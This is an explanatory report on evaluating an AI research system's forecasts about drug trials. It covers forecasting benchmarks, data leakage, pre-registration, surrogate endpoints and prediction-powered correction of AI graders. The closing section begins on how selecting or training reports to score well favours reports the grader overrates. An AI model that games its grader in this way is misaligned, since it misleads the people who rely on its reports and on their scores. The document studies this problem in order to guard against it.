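The best-known test of this kind used meta-analyses written by people. A meta-analysis pools the results of several trials into a single estimate. In 1997, LeLorier and colleagues compared 12 large trials, each with at least 1,000 patients, with 19 earlier meta-analyses on the same topics. The comparison covered 40 outcomes, according to Farber and Chang's summary of the study, *Discrepances Between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials*.

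The large trial's result agreed with the meta-analysis 68% of the time when the meta-analysis found a statistically significant treatment effect, and 67% of the time when it did not. Cohen's kappa for this agreement was 0.35. If the large trials were right, the meta-analyses were wrong on about a third of the outcomes.

These figures make the meta-analyses look worse than they were. In every disagreement, one method found a significant effect and the other did not, so the two never found significant effects in opposite directions. For example, a meta-analysis might estimate that a drug prevents 20% of heart attacks, with a margin of error from 2% to 35%, and a large trial might then estimate 12%, with a margin from −1% to 23%. Only the first result is significant, so the two count as a disagreement, although both could easily come from a drug that prevents 15%. LeLorier and colleagues found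 a significant difference between the estimates themselves for only 5 of the 40 outcomes.

An earlier comparison, *Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials* (Cappelleri et al., 1996), was also more favorable to meta-analyses. It found 15 disagreements and plausible explanations for ten of them. In five, untreated patients in the small and large trials had different rates of illness. Four came from differences in how researchers ran the trials, and one may have come from publication bias, where disappointing trials stay unpublished.

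Furukawa, Streiner and Hori (2000), in *Discrepancies among megatrials*, questioned whether large trials give reliable answers to test predictions against. They found 289 pairs of large trials that had tested the same treatment on the same kind of patient for the same outcome. The kappa between the two trials' conclusions was 0.40, and for pairs of large trials from LeLorier's own article it was 0.33. A meta-analysis thus predicted a large trial's conclusion about as well as another large trial would have. If A's trial succeeds, a repeat might fail, so no report can be expected to predict a trial much better than a repeat of it would.

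Kastrati and colleagues counted a trial as large only if it had at least 10,000 participants, rather than 1,000. On average, smaller trials gave the same results as the large ones, but those published by the time of the first large trial were slightly too optimistic. If early trials suggest that a drug cuts the odds of a heart attack by 20%, the large trial would on average show a cut of about 16%. Small trials that came out after a large one tended to agree with it, which hid the early optimism in the overall average. A backtest without a strict cut-off date would also have missed this optimism.

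### Proof of Time

AI researchers have applied the same idea to their own field, where papers appear quickly and leave a public record. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, give a model an offline archive of material from before a cut-off date, usually January 2025, and ask about what came later. The benchmark has 1,122 questions in four groups:

| Subject | Typical question | Source of the answer | Effect of letting the model explore the archive |
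|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Which of these four papers will have the most citations? | Google Scholar, late 2025 | Accuracy rose by about 10 points |
| Awards | Which of four tiers did this paper reach, from "Findings" to "Best"? | Conference award lists | Little change |
| Researchers | Which of these anonymous papers did this professor write? | The professor's 2025 papers | Accuracy rose from almost zero to about two thirds |
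| AI progress | In which 20-point range does this model's test score fall? | Public leaderboards | Close to the maximum either way |

The large gain on questions about researchers probably reflects access to the archive more than better judgement, because a model without the archive could not look up a professor's earlier papers. The models did poorly on the award questions, which come closest to testing whether they can recognise good research. The best of 11 models placed 34% of the new papers in the right tier, compared with 25% for random guessing.

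### ForeSci

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests decisions instead of recall of single facts, which brings it closer to a research report. Its 500 tasks cover four areas of AI research. A model has to predict which direction will gain momentum, identify a bottleneck and what removing it would make possible, rank options for a research team, or choose a suitable venue for a project. The answer key comes mostly from papers that appeared in the three or six months after the cut-off. Language models drafted the key and experts checked it.

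Tian and colleagues compared models that answered from memory with AI agents that worked through an archive of earlier papers. With GPT-5.2, the agents matched the answer key only slightly better than the model did from memory, scoring 0.64 to 0.65 against 0.62. Their answers were noticeably more persuasive, scoring 0.74 to 0.75 against 0.69 on a measure trained on people's ratings.

One agent's research plan scored 0.89 for tracing its decisions to evidence but 0.20 for agreeing with the answer key. The agent ranked one problem last because the tools for working on it were immature, but the key ranked it first. The evidence was relevant, but the agent drew the wrong conclusion from it. Tian and colleagues then added a check before the final answer that made agents, for example, separate causes from symptoms. The check raised agreement with the key by 0.03.

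### Truth or popularity?

Citations, awards and research trends are easier to check than the quality of an idea, which is why Ye and colleagues call their benchmark "semi-verifiable." Their citation counts cover only the first few months after publication. A paper can become popular in that time, but that is usually too soon for anyone to find out whether it is correct. The models also saw the authors' names, so they could have predicted citations from fame. Award lists record what committees liked, and the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 agreed on only three of their top papers.

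ForeSci rewards predicting what researchers will work on next. That is the right thing to test if the foundation wants to know which fields will be crowded in a year. But researchers also follow money and fashion. In 2018, a similar test for medicine might have involved predicting which blood marker would attract the most new studies, and a system could have earned full marks by naming a marker that later proved worthless.

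Another problem with this kind of answer key is that vague predictions are easy to match. "Better methods for heart disease", for example, would match many later papers. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models propose five research ideas and then looked for later papers that matched them. With the same prompting method, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had at least one match in 95% of tests, compared with 76% for the more capable GPT-4.1. An assessment that ignored the later papers found that Qwen's ideas were broader, but Li and colleagues cannot say how much of its lead came from this.

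### Which of two research ideas works better?

The results of experiments are a better answer key. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, described two AI research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which one had performed better. The answer was whichever idea won on most of the tests in a published paper that compared them. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, gave it a search tool limited to papers from before June 2024, and tested it on newer pairs:

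| Who predicted | Number of pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the search tool but no special training | 1,585 | 51.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with the search tool and training | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| The same trained system | 45 | 64.4% |
| Majority of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |

The experts, 25 researchers in language processing, spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. As a group they did no better than chance, which fits the earlier finding that reviewers' scores for research ideas barely predicted how the experiments turned out.

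The system's lead over the experts is much less certain than its 77% on the full test. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64%) and the experts got 22 (49%), each with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The best expert on each topic came within two pairs of the system, though Wen and colleagues picked those experts after seeing who had done best. The scoring was stricter for the system, whose answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places, while the experts answered only once.

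The answer key also has a weakness. Researchers usually compare their own new method with older ones and rarely publish a method that loses, so a model could score well by working out which idea was the researchers' own. But the system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won, so it was probably doing more than that. Wen and colleagues also tested it on ideas from an unpublished set of 35 that researchers had already tried out, and it was right 63.6% of the time. This is probably a better guide than 77% to how the system would do on new ideas, though it is based on far fewer ideas.

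### Leakage from training data

A model that read about a trial's result during training can "predict" it without any skill at forecasting. The usual defence is to ask only about events after the model's training data ends. Developers announce these cut-off dates, but outsiders can rarely check them. Tian and colleagues searched 5,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 for names that had appeared only after the cut-off. They read the 117 suspicious mentions they found and concluded that none was leakage. Such a search would catch a model that names a later paper, but not one that has learned about a later trend without naming anything.

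Comparing old questions with new ones is another way to look for leakage. Ye and colleagues asked about awards from before and after the cut-off. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 47% of the older papers and 30% of the newer ones, as one would expect if it remembered some winners. But seven of the 11 models did better on the newer papers, including GPT-5.2, which scored 29% on those and 4% on the older ones. The two sets of papers may have differed in difficulty, so the comparison cannot show how much the models remembered.

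The problem is much harder for questions that take years to answer. Suppose a model's training data ends in January 2026 and the foundation runs its backtest in December 2026. Only trials that reported in those 11 months would be safe to use, and the model may have read years of news about them. The backtest could test forecasts up to 11 months ahead, but the foundation needs a forecast four years ahead. If the backtest used a 2018 cut-off instead, it could test four-year forecasts, but the model may already know the results. To avoid both problems, the foundation would need to test a model trained only on text from before 2019, and it would learn little about the system it uses now.

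### Leakage from search results

Even a model with no memory of an event can find the answer through a search engine. A web page from 2018 may include a correction from 2022, and an obscure drug may turn up in more search results because it later succeeded. Filtering by publication date does not reliably prevent either problem. Li and colleagues sorted papers by the date of first submission, but they warn that the text needs a separate check because authors can revise a paper later.

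An offline archive, which both *Proof of Time* and *ForeSci* use, is safer but makes the test less realistic, because a deep research system normally searches the live web. A carelessly prepared archive can still leak the answers. Wen and colleagues had a language model describe the ideas from papers that also contained the results. They told the model to leave the results out, but the wording could still hint at them, for example by describing one method more enthusiastically.

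### Leakage through recognisable names

A company's name can give away its outcome. *From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) reports a small pilot of RouteCast, a business-plan scoring system that the paper's author is also developing commercially. The pilot used descriptions of 21 start-ups that had joined Y Combinator between 2012 and 2014. Six later did well and 15 did not. A language model that judged the descriptions without names had an AUC of 0.678, or about a 68% chance of scoring a random success above a random failure. With the companies' identities included, the model's AUC was 0.761. RouteCast's AUC was 0.756.

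Leakage would produce such an increase, but 21 cases are too few to establish that it did. Six successes and 15 failures make 90 success-failure pairs, and the difference between the two AUCs amounts to ranking about seven and a half more of those pairs correctly. A single successful start-up moving above eight failures in the ranking could account for all of it. The margins of error, 0.42 to 0.90 and 0.52 to 0.94, mostly overlap.

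The pilot's list of cases marks six of the 21 start-ups as recognisable, including four of the six successes but only two of the 15 failures. Ranking the start-ups by that mark alone would give an AUC of 0.77, as good as any method in the pilot. Companies become well known because they succeed, so a model can do well by preferring the ones it has heard of. Removing the names may not prevent this, because a model could recognise a start-up from an unusual product, or a drug from a detail such as "412 patients over 24 weeks".

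The foundation can check for this leakage by asking the model to identify each disguised drug and rerunning the test without the archive. If the forecasts are just as accurate without sources, the system is probably relying on memory. Leakage usually raises scores, so a poor result in a backtest is easier to believe than a good one. If the system cannot beat the simple 27.5% rule even with some help from memory, the foundation has good reason to ignore its forecast for A.

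### Live forecasting tests

A live test avoids leakage by asking about events that have not happened yet. The best-known example for AI is ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and regularly adds new questions. In October 2025, the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These are Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty, and lower is better. If the models kept improving at the same rate, they would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models released since then may already have done so.

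Live results always lag behind the newest models, because forecasts can't be scored until the answers arrive. A backtest scores hundreds of forecasts at once, so it is more useful for choosing between versions of a system. A live test can then show whether the chosen version performs as well when nobody knows the answers. The foundation could do both by running its backtest now and asking the system to forecast the results of every similar trial due to report in the next year.

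### Registering predictions in advance

A live test is convincing only if nobody can alter or quietly drop forecasts after the results arrive. The foundation should record each forecast with the date, the version of the system and the sources the system used, then deposit the file somewhere the foundation cannot edit it. If the forecast has to stay private, the foundation can instead publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if even one character is changed.

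The RouteCast pilot used past cases, but it shows why committing in advance to report the result helps. Manchuliantsau tested whether splitting each business plan into steps and estimating a probability for each would improve the rankings. Before matching the scores with the outcomes, Manchuliantsau fixed them, recorded their fingerprint, and committed to reporting even a tie or a loss. The AUC was 0.144 lower with the steps, with a margin of error from −0.471 to +0.176, so the pilot detected no benefit. Without the commitment, an author with a product to sell could easily have left this result out.

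Each prediction also needs resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding whether it came true. "A will work" is too vague to score. For A's large trial, the criteria might be:

| What to settle in advance | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | Significantly fewer heart attacks on A than on placebo, at the 5% level |
| Measure | The main outcome in the protocol as it stands today |
| Source | The trial's registry entry or, failing that, its first journal article |
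| Deadline | 31 December 2030 |
| Trial stops early because of harm or lack of effect | Counts as a failure |
| Trial stops early because money runs out | Prediction is void |
| Results arrive after the deadline | Prediction stays open for one more year, then is void |
| Judge | Someone who has not seen the forecasts |

Unusual cases deserve the most thought, because people will be tempted to settle them in favour of their own forecasts. The RouteCast pilot began with 26 start-ups and left out five whose outcomes were mixed. That may have been reasonable, but counting them as failures or successes could have changed every AUC. The foundation also has to decide how to score its forecast for B if nobody funds the large trial. If it registers "B's large trial will succeed if someone funds it", the forecast would then be void instead of counting as a failure.

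Manchuliantsau also proposes registering milestones that come due after 30, 90 and 180 days. For A, these could include enrolling the first 500 patients by June or passing the first safety review. The foundation would then have some scores within months, but predicting how fast a hospital recruits patients is a different skill from predicting whether a drug prevents heart attacks.

### From fast and old questions to slow and new ones

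Questions that resolve quickly can give a misleading picture of the rest. Suppose 100 large trials start in the same year and 40 of them will eventually succeed. After two years, 20 have ended, and 18 of those stopped early because the drug was not working. A forecaster who predicted failure for every trial would be right on 90% of those 20. Of the 80 trials still running, 38 will succeed, so the same forecaster will be right on only 53% of them. To avoid this, the foundation should group trials by start year and score each group only when nearly all its trials have ended.

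Fast questions can also reward a different skill from slow ones. Research fields mostly continue their existing work over three to six months, so a system can do well on *ForeSci* by extending recent trends. Recent publishing trends are little help in predicting whether a drug prevents heart attacks, because that depends on how the body works. Among human forecasters, specialists had an advantage in long-range forecasts on only some subjects.

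Old questions can cover the full four years, but medicine has changed since 2018. If most patients now take a better standard treatment, a new drug has fewer heart attacks left to prevent, and a success rate from older trials may be too high for new ones. Something similar may have happened in the third round of the Predicting Replicability Challenge, where systems tuned on one set of studies gave probabilities that were too high for another.

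The foundation can measure part of this loss. It could tune the system on trials with results from before 2015, test it on trials with later results, and then test it again on a different type of heart drug. If the Brier score rises from 0.15 to 0.19 on the different type, the foundation should expect a similar loss on A, which is newer than all the drugs tested. If the score hardly changes, the system's forecast for A deserves more weight, though the foundation still can't rule out that the model had memorized the old results.

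Backtests help much less with claims that no trial result can settle, such as whether the evidence as a whole favours A or whether A's benefit is worth its risk.

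## How can a few late answers correct many quick grades?

Suppose the foundation joins several others like it, and together they have 1,000 reports from the same deep research system. An automated grader can pass or reject all of them in an afternoon. The foundations count a report as sound if its main conclusion still stands after four years, under rules they wrote down in advance. Checking this costs hundreds of dollars per report, so they can afford to check about 50. Those 50 late answers can correct the average of the 1,000 quick grades, but only if the foundations choose the 50 reports properly.

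### When a proxy may stand in for an outcome

In medical research, a surrogate is a quick measurement that replaces a slow outcome. Drug A's blood marker is a surrogate for heart attacks, and a grader's pass is a surrogate for the soundness of a report.

A surrogate can be closely correlated with the outcome and still mislead. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), Prentice proposed the stricter criterion that once we know how the surrogate has changed in a patient, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve our prediction of the outcome. Suppose that among patients whose marker fell by 20%, 4 in 100 on placebo have a heart attack, compared with 6 in 100 on A. The marker fails Prentice's criterion, because A must be affecting heart attacks in some way the marker does not capture.

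*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of the statistics of surrogates, calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Testing the criterion also requires data on the outcome, so nobody can confirm in advance that the marker meets it for A.

### The CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows what can happen when a plausible surrogate fails. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra heartbeats, so doctors had good reason to hope the drugs would save lives. The CAST researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra heartbeats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

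After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

A mid-1980s report recommending these drugs could have had perfect citations and still relied on the same unsupported inference as the report on A, but from extra heartbeats instead of the blood marker.

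Like a surrogate, a late answer about one group may not hold for another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied CAST's result to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied.

### The surrogate index

One short-term measure will rarely capture everything a treatment does, but several together might. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them into one prediction of the long-term outcome. Researchers first learn how to predict the outcome from the short-term measures, using older records that contain both. They then apply that prediction to a new experiment where only the short-term measures are available so far.

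In the simplest version, they multiply the treatment's effect on each measure by that measure's weight in the older records and add the results. Suppose A lowers the marker by 26 percentage points more than placebo but raises blood pressure by 2 points. In the older records, each 10-point drop in the marker goes with 0.4 fewer heart attacks per 100 patients, and each extra point of blood pressure goes with 0.1 more. The index predicts that A will prevent 2.6 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.84 heart attacks per 100 patients.

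The same method could compare two versions of a deep research system, with source checks and rubric scores as the short-term measures. It depends on these assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means for drug A | How it could fail for two versions of a research system |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | The patients on A and on placebo do not differ in other ways that matter | The newer version gets the easier questions |
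| Surrogacy | A affects heart attacks only through the short-term measures | The newer version reasons worse in a way that no score detects |
| Comparability | The measures predict heart attacks equally well in the older records and in the trial | The older reports were about well-studied drugs and the newer ones are not |

Random assignment ensures unconfoundedness, as it did when Si and colleagues assigned research ideas to the people who tested them. The other two assumptions are harder to defend. Hidden causes that affect both the marker and the outcome can violate surrogacy even if A works only through the marker. For example, people who exercise may have both lower markers and fewer heart attacks, which makes the marker look more useful than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding leads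 to overestimates of long-term effects.

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. Researchers had followed its participants for nine years, and in Riverside County the programme raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set that answer aside and tried to recover it from Riverside's early results, using records from three other places to link early employment, earnings and welfare payments to the nine-year average. With the first year and a half of results, their method gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the early effect on employment would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because much of the effect faded.

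This is an impressive result, but after only three months of data the index would have given an estimate of 1.1 points. Athey and colleagues could tell that a year and a half was long enough only because they had the nine-year data. With a year and a half of data, the programme passed their test of surrogacy but failed their test of comparability, so the estimate was close even though one assumption did not hold. If surrogacy was not assumed, the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Athey and colleagues also prove that nobody can test the assumptions from the data when the long-term outcome is missing from the experiment. They suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results.

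Online platforms have more experience with surrogates than almost anyone, because they run thousands of short experiments but care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from 15 such platforms. The participants largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a paper on surrogates at Netflix, concludes that keeping experiments short is probably worth the loss of reliability, because a company can then run more of them.

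However, two months is much shorter than four years, and the exceptions included changes to the quality of content, which is what the foundations want to judge. Facebook switched off several quality signals, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The participants concluded that validating a surrogate requires at least a few long experiments, and that people can learn a great deal from even a few.

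### Prediction-powered inference

The foundations can avoid assuming surrogacy if they follow up a random sample of the same reports that they graded. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general way to combine a few true answers with many machine predictions. For an average, the formula is:

estimate = mean grade over all reports + mean of (truth − grade) over the reports followed up

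A pass counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, and truth is 1 for a sound report and 0 for an unsound one. The second term measures how far the grader is off on average. The method needs no assumptions about how the grader works. The estimate is right on average even if the grader is terrible, but a better grader makes it more precise.

Suppose 30 of the 50 reports turn out to be sound. Here is how the formula works with a good grader and a poor one:

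| | Good grader | Poor grader |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all 1,000 reports passed | 66% | 80% |
| Passed among the 50 followed up | 33 | 41 |
| Sound reports among those passed | 29 | 28 |
| Unsound reports passed by mistake | 4 | 13 |
| Sound reports rejected by mistake | 1 | 2 |
| Mean of (truth − grade) | (1 − 4)/50 = −6 points | (2 − 13)/50 = −22 points |
| Corrected estimate | 66 − 6 = 60% | 80 − 22 = 58% |
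| Standard error | 4.6 points | 7.2 points |

The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from using a sample, and the margin of error is about twice as large. If the foundations ignored the grader and used only the 50 outcomes, they would estimate that 60% of the reports are sound, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the standard error when the method corrects an AI grader. It has one part for the grades and one for the corrections. The good grader's 1,000 grades contribute 0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000 = 0.0002. Among the 50 reports followed up, (truth − grade) is 0 for 45, −1 for four and +1 for one. The mean square is 5/50, or 0.1, and subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 0.0964. Dividing by 50 gives 0.0019 for the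 corrections. The two parts add up to about 0.0022, and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.046, or 4.6 points.

To get the same precision without a grader, the foundations would have to follow up about 110 reports instead of 50. But almost all of the remaining error comes from the follow-ups, so grading another 100,000 reports would only reduce the standard error from 4.6 points to 4.4.

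The poor grader grades 35 of the 50 reports correctly, only five more than a grader that passed everything. Correcting its mistakes adds more noise than its grades remove. The foundations would do better to ignore it, because the standard error of their estimate is 7.2 points with it and 6.9 without it.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this problem by giving the grades an adjustable weight. At a weight of 0, the grades have no effect, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. With the best weights, about 0.8 for the good grader and 0.4 for the poor one, the standard errors in this example fall to 4.4 and 6.5 points. Using the poor grader then reduces the standard error about as much as seven extra follow-ups would.

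All of these figures describe the whole set of reports, but the foundation mostly wants to know about one. The 50 outcomes can also be used to estimate the chance that a single report is sound. If the good grader passes the report on A, that chance is about 29/33, or 88%. If the poor grader passes it, the chance is only about 28/41, or 68%, not much better than the 60% that applies to any report in the set.

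### What counts as the truth

AI researchers have started to use this method, but they usually treat human judgements as the correct answers. For example, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses a small set of human labels to correct AI grades of search results, and tests this on a public benchmark and a live product. The corrected figure is an unbiased estimate of how people would have graded all the results. For search results, that may be close to what the developers want to know.

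Experts can also be wrong about research reports. If cardiologists supply the 50 answers, the method estimates how many of the 1,000 reports cardiologists would accept. If nearly all cardiologists wrongly trust the blood marker, the corrected figure will include their mistake, and its small standard error will not reflect it.

### Why each system needs its own follow-ups

An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from screening for disease. It uses the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of sound reports that it passes, and its specificity, the share of unsound reports that it rejects:

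estimate = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The good grader has a sensitivity of 29/30 and a specificity of 16/20, so the estimate is (0.66 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.80 − 1), or 60%, with a standard error of about 5.7 points. For the poor grader, the denominator is only 0.28, which magnifies errors, and the estimate is 53% with a standard error of about 18 points. Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than this estimator.

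The older method could save the foundations money by letting them measure a grader's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them, provided both are the same for every research system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this shortcut by comparing two small language models on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The two AI graders were much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's, and their raw grades put Gemma about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' grades with the same error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points with one grader and 22 with the other, and neither margin of error included zero.

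Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate answers for each model, put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14 or 15 points, which was too high. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equal, the shared correction again put Gemma clearly behind, while the separate corrections gave a gap of about one point that could easily have been zero.

Fiedler advises evaluators to report a grader's error rates separately for each model, and to make weaker claims when those rates are high or differ greatly between models. The foundations therefore cannot safely use 50 follow-ups of one system's reports to correct the grades of another's.

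### Verification bias

The calculations so far assume that the foundations choose the 50 reports at random. In practice, they would probably follow up on the reports they liked, because they act on those. This causes verification bias, which medical researchers know from screening tests. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so they learn little about how many of the other men have cancer.

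Suppose a new, stricter grader passes only 400 of the 1,000 reports. The foundations follow up all 400, but only 60 of the 600 that the grader rejected:

| | All 1,000 reports | The 460 followed up |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, passed | 360 | 360 |
| Sound, rejected | 240 | 24 |
| Unsound, passed | 40 | 40 |
| Unsound, rejected | 360 | 36 |
| Share of reports that are sound | 60% | 83% |
| Share of reports judged correctly | 72% | 86% |
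| Sensitivity | 60% | 94% |
| Specificity | 90% | 47% |

The grader wrongly rejects 240 sound reports, but the foundations discover only 24 of them, so they think the grader catches nearly every sound report when it misses two in five. Its specificity looks worse than it is because most of the unsound reports it correctly rejected are missing from the follow-up. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same overestimate of sensitivity and underestimate of specificity when only patients who test positive receive the definitive test.

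The platforms at the workshop had a similar problem. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the platforms tend to stop obviously bad changes early, so most of their long-term evidence is about changes that looked good at the start.

The simplest remedy is to choose reports for follow-up at random. The foundations can also favour some reports, as long as they record each report's chance of selection and weight it by 1 divided by that chance. In the example, if they chose the 60 rejected reports at random, each had a 10% chance and counts as ten reports. The 24 sound ones then stand for 240 and the 36 unsound ones for 360, which restores the first column of the table. Medical researchers often use the Begg–Greenes method, which does much the same. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening* explains that the method uses the patients whose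 condition doctors have checked to estimate how many of the others are ill.

Reweighting works badly when it relies on very few cases. If the foundations followed up only six of the rejected reports, each would count as 100, so one more or one fewer sound report would change the total by 100. Reweighting does not work for reports that had no chance of selection. If nobody funds a drug that a report advised against, no weight can recover what its trial would have shown. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which selects pairs of AI answers for people to compare, therefore keeps every pair's chance of selection above a fixed minimum.

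### How many reports to follow up

Suppose the foundations have $80,000 to evaluate the 1,000 reports, and face these (invented) prices:

| Step | Price per report | Reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source check and automated grade | $5 | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| Expert verdict | $200 | 150 | $30,000 |
| Four-year follow-up | $700 | 50 | $35,000 |
| Reserve | – | – | $10,000 |

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive a rule for how often to pay for an expensive answer when a cheap one is available. If each report has the same chance of selection, the best share to follow up is:

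√( (price of a grade / price of a follow-up) × E / (V − E) )

E is the grader's mean squared error and V is the variance of the truth. The good grader has an E of 0.1, and V is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The best share of graded reports to follow up is √(5/700 × 0.1/0.14), or about 7%. With the $40,000 set aside for grades and follow-ups, the foundations would ideally grade about 730 reports and follow up 52. They already have 1,000 reports and grading is cheap, so grading them all and following up 50 is close enough to the ideal.

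The poor grader has an E of 0.3, which is larger than V, so the rule is to drop the grader and spend all $40,000 on 57 follow-ups.

The foundations can do better still by following up more of the reports the grader is likely to get wrong. A report's best chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error on it, up to a maximum of 100%. If the grader misgrades 40% of borderline reports and 10% of clear ones, a borderline report should have twice the chance of selection, because √0.4 is twice √0.1. Nobody knows these error rates at the start, a practical difficulty that Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues acknowledge. The foundations could begin with a guess and improve it as the expert verdicts arrive.

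### Which reports get which check

Every report gets a source check and a grade, because these cost so little. The grader then sorts the reports into three groups, and the foundations draw lots within each group:

| Group | Reports | Read by an expert | Followed for four years | Each follow-up counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | 500 | 50 | 20 | 25 reports |
| Borderline | 300 | 75 | 20 | 15 reports |
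| Clear fail | 200 | 25 | 10 | 20 reports |

The square-root rule would divide the 50 follow-ups into about 19, 23 and 8, with the 8 going to the clear fails. The plan moves a few more to the clear fails so that at least ten of them get a follow-up, because a handful of cases would give only a poor estimate of how many good reports the grader rejects.

The foundations choose the 50 follow-ups from the 150 reports that experts have read, so each late answer tests both an expert and the grader. The experts should not see the grades first, because the grades could influence their verdicts. The experts can also comment on questions that no outcome will settle, such as how to weigh heart attacks against bleeds. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) studies the related question of how to split a fixed budget between different kinds of human judgement on AI outputs.

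The report on A should have a 100% chance of selection, because the foundation will follow A's trial regardless of the lottery result. It should count as one report and not stand in for any others.

### How the results revise the grader

The expert verdicts arrive within a few weeks. Suppose the experts accept 45 of the 50 clear passes, 45 of the 75 borderline reports and 5 of the 25 clear fails. Weighting each group's acceptance rate by its share of the 1,000 reports gives an estimate that experts would accept 67% of them (0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%). The foundations can use this estimate until outcomes arrive.

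After a year, eight of the 20 borderline reports in the follow-up have proved unsound. The foundations cannot yet calculate a final rate, because confirming that a report is sound may take longer than finding that it is unsound. But at most 12 of the 20 can be sound, so the foundations should stop treating a borderline grade as a weak pass.

They should also read the eight failures. If five of these reports assumed that a drug that improves a blood marker must prevent heart attacks, the foundations can add a criterion about this to the rubric and regrade all 1,000 reports with $5,000 from the reserve. The new grader will do well on the failures that prompted the change, so measuring its errors on the same reports would make it look too accurate. The foundations can avoid this by using half of the follow-ups to revise the rubric and the other half to measure the new grader's errors. They can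 then swap the halves and average the results.

Suppose that after four years, 18 of the 20 clear passes, 9 of the 20 borderline reports and 1 of the 10 clear fails have proved sound. The weighted estimate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 45% + 0.2 × 10%, or 60.5%, with a standard error of about 5 points. Without the weights, it would be 28/50, or 56%. The foundations can now treat a clear pass as roughly a 90% chance that a report is sound, and a borderline grade as roughly a 45% chance. The experts accepted 60% of the borderline reports, which may have been too generous, but 20 outcomes are too few to be sure.

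The 50 outcomes will remain useful if a better grader becomes available, because the foundations can run it on the same reports and compare its grades with the known answers. The outcomes will be much less useful if the foundations switch to a new research system, because the grader may misjudge that system's reports in different ways. The $5,000 left in the reserve would pay for seven follow-ups of the new system's reports, far too few to correct their grades.

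## What happens when reports are written or selected to score well?

The foundations learn from the 50 follow-ups how often their grader is wrong about ordinary reports. Those error rates stop applying if the foundations use grades to choose between drafts, or if a developer trains the research system to earn higher grades, because both practices favour reports that the grader overrates.

### Picking the best of 100 reports

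Suppose the foundation has the system write 100 reports on drugs A and B, scores them all with an automated grader, and reads only the one with the highest score. If scores and true quality are each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and are jointly normal with correlation r, a report's expected quality is r times its score. The highest of 100 scores averages about 2.5, so the expected quality of the report the foundation reads is about 2.5r.

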